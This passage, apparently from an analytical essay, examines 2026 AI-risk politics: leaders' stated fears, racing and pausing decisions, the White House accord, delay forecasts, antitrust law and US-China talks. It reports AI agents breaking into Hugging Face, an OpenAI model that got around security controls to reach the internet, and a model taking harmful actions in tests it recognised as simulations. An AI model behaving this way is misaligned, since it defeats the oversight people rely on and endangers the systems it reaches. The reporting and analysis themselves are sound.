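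Smith cannot fully explain the reaction, because Coxon said little that was new. Geoffrey Hinton had given a similar warning when he left Google in 2023, as had several researchers who later left OpenAI and Anthropic, and surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers took the risk of extinction seriously. Smith suggests that people may have been readier to listen because of the Hugging Face attack, because AI had recently solved a famous problem in mathematics, or because everyone could see how capable it had become. If he is right, people became afraid when they could connect an old warning with something they had seen AI do.

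### Whether people should be more afraid

Smith's subtitle says that both sceptics and China need to be "properly scared". Including China matters because fear on one side alone may achieve little. A government that fears AI still has a reason to race if it expects an unafraid rival to go ahead. In brinkmanship, the side known to be more afraid also tends to do worse. The September alarm was largely American, so it did not by itself give American leaders any reason to expect Chinese restraint.

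The Stanford article would discourage this kind of fear. In it, CISAC objects to comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, and warns that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. It compares AI instead to nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways.

This is a fair description of disinformation and polarisation. But those harms would not kill the head of an AI company, so if they are the main danger, personal exposure gives that person little reason to be careful. The article also dates from about 2024, before AI agents were breaking into companies on their own, and its account fits a sudden loss of control less well. A slow danger can also frighten leaders if somebody makes it definite enough. Gorbachev, for example, said that research on nuclear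 winter had spurred him to act.

Fear can also lead to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his bag. Attacks like this put executives in personal danger, but give them more reason to hire guards than to test their models for longer.

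### Whether the danger is real

Nobody during the Cold War doubted that nuclear warheads worked. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and scientists who debated nuclear winter disagreed about how much harm it would add to the destruction everyone already expected from a nuclear war.

Informed people disagree about whether AI could escape control and kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research organisation in California, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect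 AI to change a great deal, but object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

Most researchers are somewhere in between. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In an earlier survey that Smith quotes, the average estimate was 15 to 20 percent, well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. Even one person's estimate can vary widely. Hinton has called 10 percent within 20 years a reasonable number, but has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

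Each side tends to suspect the other's motives. Alexander wrote to answer the charge that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products or keep out competitors, and the survey is good evidence against that charge, since most of the respondents were academics. Harris suspects that some of the optimists are lying and that others don't see the problem because their salaries depend on not seeing it. That may be true of some company employees, but it does not explain the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, who work at a university. Harris also said that some of the people who dismiss the danger in public are building bunkers, though he named nobody. A bunker might protect its owner from riots or an epidemic, but it probably could not protect them from a superintelligence that had already defeated everyone else.

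The disagreement matters because two people who are equally afraid of dying can reach opposite decisions. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and rivals are sure to hold back, racing makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below 10 percent. A developer who puts the chance at 1 percent goes ahead, while one who puts it at 20 percent stops. Kennedy's advisers were similarly divided over whether to attack Cuba.

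When there are several developers, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk is most likely to proceed, and that estimate may be low because it is mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse as the number of developers grows, even if most of them judge the risk correctly.

People also disagree about when and how the danger would arrive. Decker accepts that AI could one day kill everyone but sees no realistic way for it to happen in the next three years. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate should depend on whether AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, though he is worried about engineered viruses. Developers who agree that AI is dangerous may therefore still take different precautions, or delay them.

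Better evidence could reduce the disagreement. Before the first atomic test, physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would not catch fire, but no one has a comparable calculation for a new AI model. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. In a later reconstruction of a similar test, the model took seriously harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the models correctly said before acting that the reconstruction was a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

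Accidents may not produce agreement about the danger either. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason he had become more worried. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Smith argued that rogue AI incidents lower his estimate of the chance of doom, apparently because he expects society to respond to them.

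## How far AI leaders who fear catastrophe have held back

Several heads of AI companies have said that their technology might cause a catastrophe, some long before the incidents of 2026. If a shared danger makes developers careful, their later actions should reflect that care.

### What they said and what they built

If Anyone Builds It collects the first three statements in the table, and the others come from later interviews.

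| Leader | Date | Stated risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | DeepMind kept growing, and Google bought it in 2014 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's survival | He co-founded OpenAI that December |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe for civilisation | Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 and Claude 4 in 2025 |
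| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity | xAI built one of the world's largest AI data centres |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | "Non-zero", with no figure | Google released Gemini 3 that November |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Legg was estimating the chance of extinction, while many people might survive the kind of catastrophe Amodei had in mind.

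On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to anything. Two months earlier Musk had signed an open letter asking companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused, and Musk announced xAI that July.

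*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. It compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about timing, but Anthropic did not slow down as its models became more capable. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

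Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. For example, it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But until 2026 no leader in the table had stopped building more powerful models out of fear.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

OpenAI was the first to pause training, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Altman said the breach had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

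On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. Amodei was one of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. It says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked for the ability to slow down later but gave up nothing themselves.

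Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the slowdown depended on other companies and governments. Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*) reports that the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

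Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But his personal stake in AI also gives him a reason to hurry. In explaining why he wanted AI soon, he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

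On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) and did not require anyone to slow down. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

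### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

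| Step in 2026 | What the companies gave up | For how long | Did it depend on rivals? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | – | Yes, and on governments | – |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic, September | Some secrecy | Open-ended | No | The evaluators |
| Call for a slowdown, September | Nothing yet | – | Yes | Evaluators, if rivals admit them |
| White House accord, September | Some secrecy and control, but no speed | Open-ended | Six companies signed together | Outside evaluators and company boards |
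| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | An earlier start on its next model | At least six weeks | No | Evaluators and staff |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Using its newest model to improve later ones | 14 days per frontier model | No | Evaluators and staff |
| Anthropic's release pause, November | Sales of new frontier models | Until safety measures catch up | No | Anyone |

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay to its next model's release if it was not satisfied by January.

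Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic shows them its training schedule.

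### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

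The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters compare when AI reaches given abilities with and without the delay, across a wide range of assumptions, and report the middle result. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

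The waiting periods would cause a longer delay if companies maintained them while AI took over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a version of the same model, so its results are not an independent check.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
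|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The model could be badly wrong about how much AI will accelerate research. But even the longer wait is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but revised that figure to 85 after the November essay.

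### Why they slowed down

Fear partly explains why AI leaders began to slow down in 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, take the companies' appeals as an admission that they do not trust themselves to control what they are making. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But these leaders had voiced such fears for years while they built faster, so fear alone does not explain the change.

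The incidents explain the timing better. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), after its pause in July, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because one of them had got around security controls and reached the internet. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay, but it was under pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

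David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, suspects another motive. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). In September he had told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He had also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Some people who do not think the danger is exaggerated are also suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

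Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which a company looking for lenient rules would be unlikely to ask for. The charge of regulatory capture fits some of his proposals better than others. Small companies would find compulsory audits harder to afford than Anthropic would. But a waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could catch up while its best model went unused.

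Commercial motives are hard to rule out. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, expected the stock market to discourage a slowdown, and AI shares did fall after the September call. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have liked that the company looked responsible, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that it had used AI to find ways to break encryption. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to wait.

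Some AI companies did hold back, but they gave up little. They slowed down only for weeks, continued their research, and acted after something had gone wrong or critics had become loud. Amodei rejects a full stop because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. One of the LessWrong readers defends this position with the saviour premium, the argument that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that trusts its rivals less than itself.

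### The antitrust obstacle

Rivals could avoid that bet by slowing down together, but American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits, and a promise among rivals to train or release fewer models could look like one. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case.

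Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

Critics think this is an excuse. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks asked why the companies needed government permission to slow down. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the line "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did two months later. But his question does not address the fear of losing to a rival that keeps going. A binding promise from that rival to slow down too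 could ease the fear, though it might violate antitrust law.

Rivals can legally lobby together for a law that would bind them all. But in September, neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to pass one, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Soviet leaders did not have this problem, because their governments owned the weapons and could sign treaties about them. They started with agreements that needed little inspection, such as the hotline and the test ban. After 1972 each side used satellites to count the other's missile launchers, and the 1987 missile treaty let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

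The evaluators inside Anthropic are the closest AI equivalent to those inspectors, but they can see only what happens at companies that let them in. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what model is being trained there.

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline, like the one set up in 1963, would not require either side to give anything up. The two governments have not agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

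Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims are in tension, since China would be making a deal with a country that is trying to keep it behind. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

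Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, so American companies would lose their lead long before they finished unless China slowed down too.
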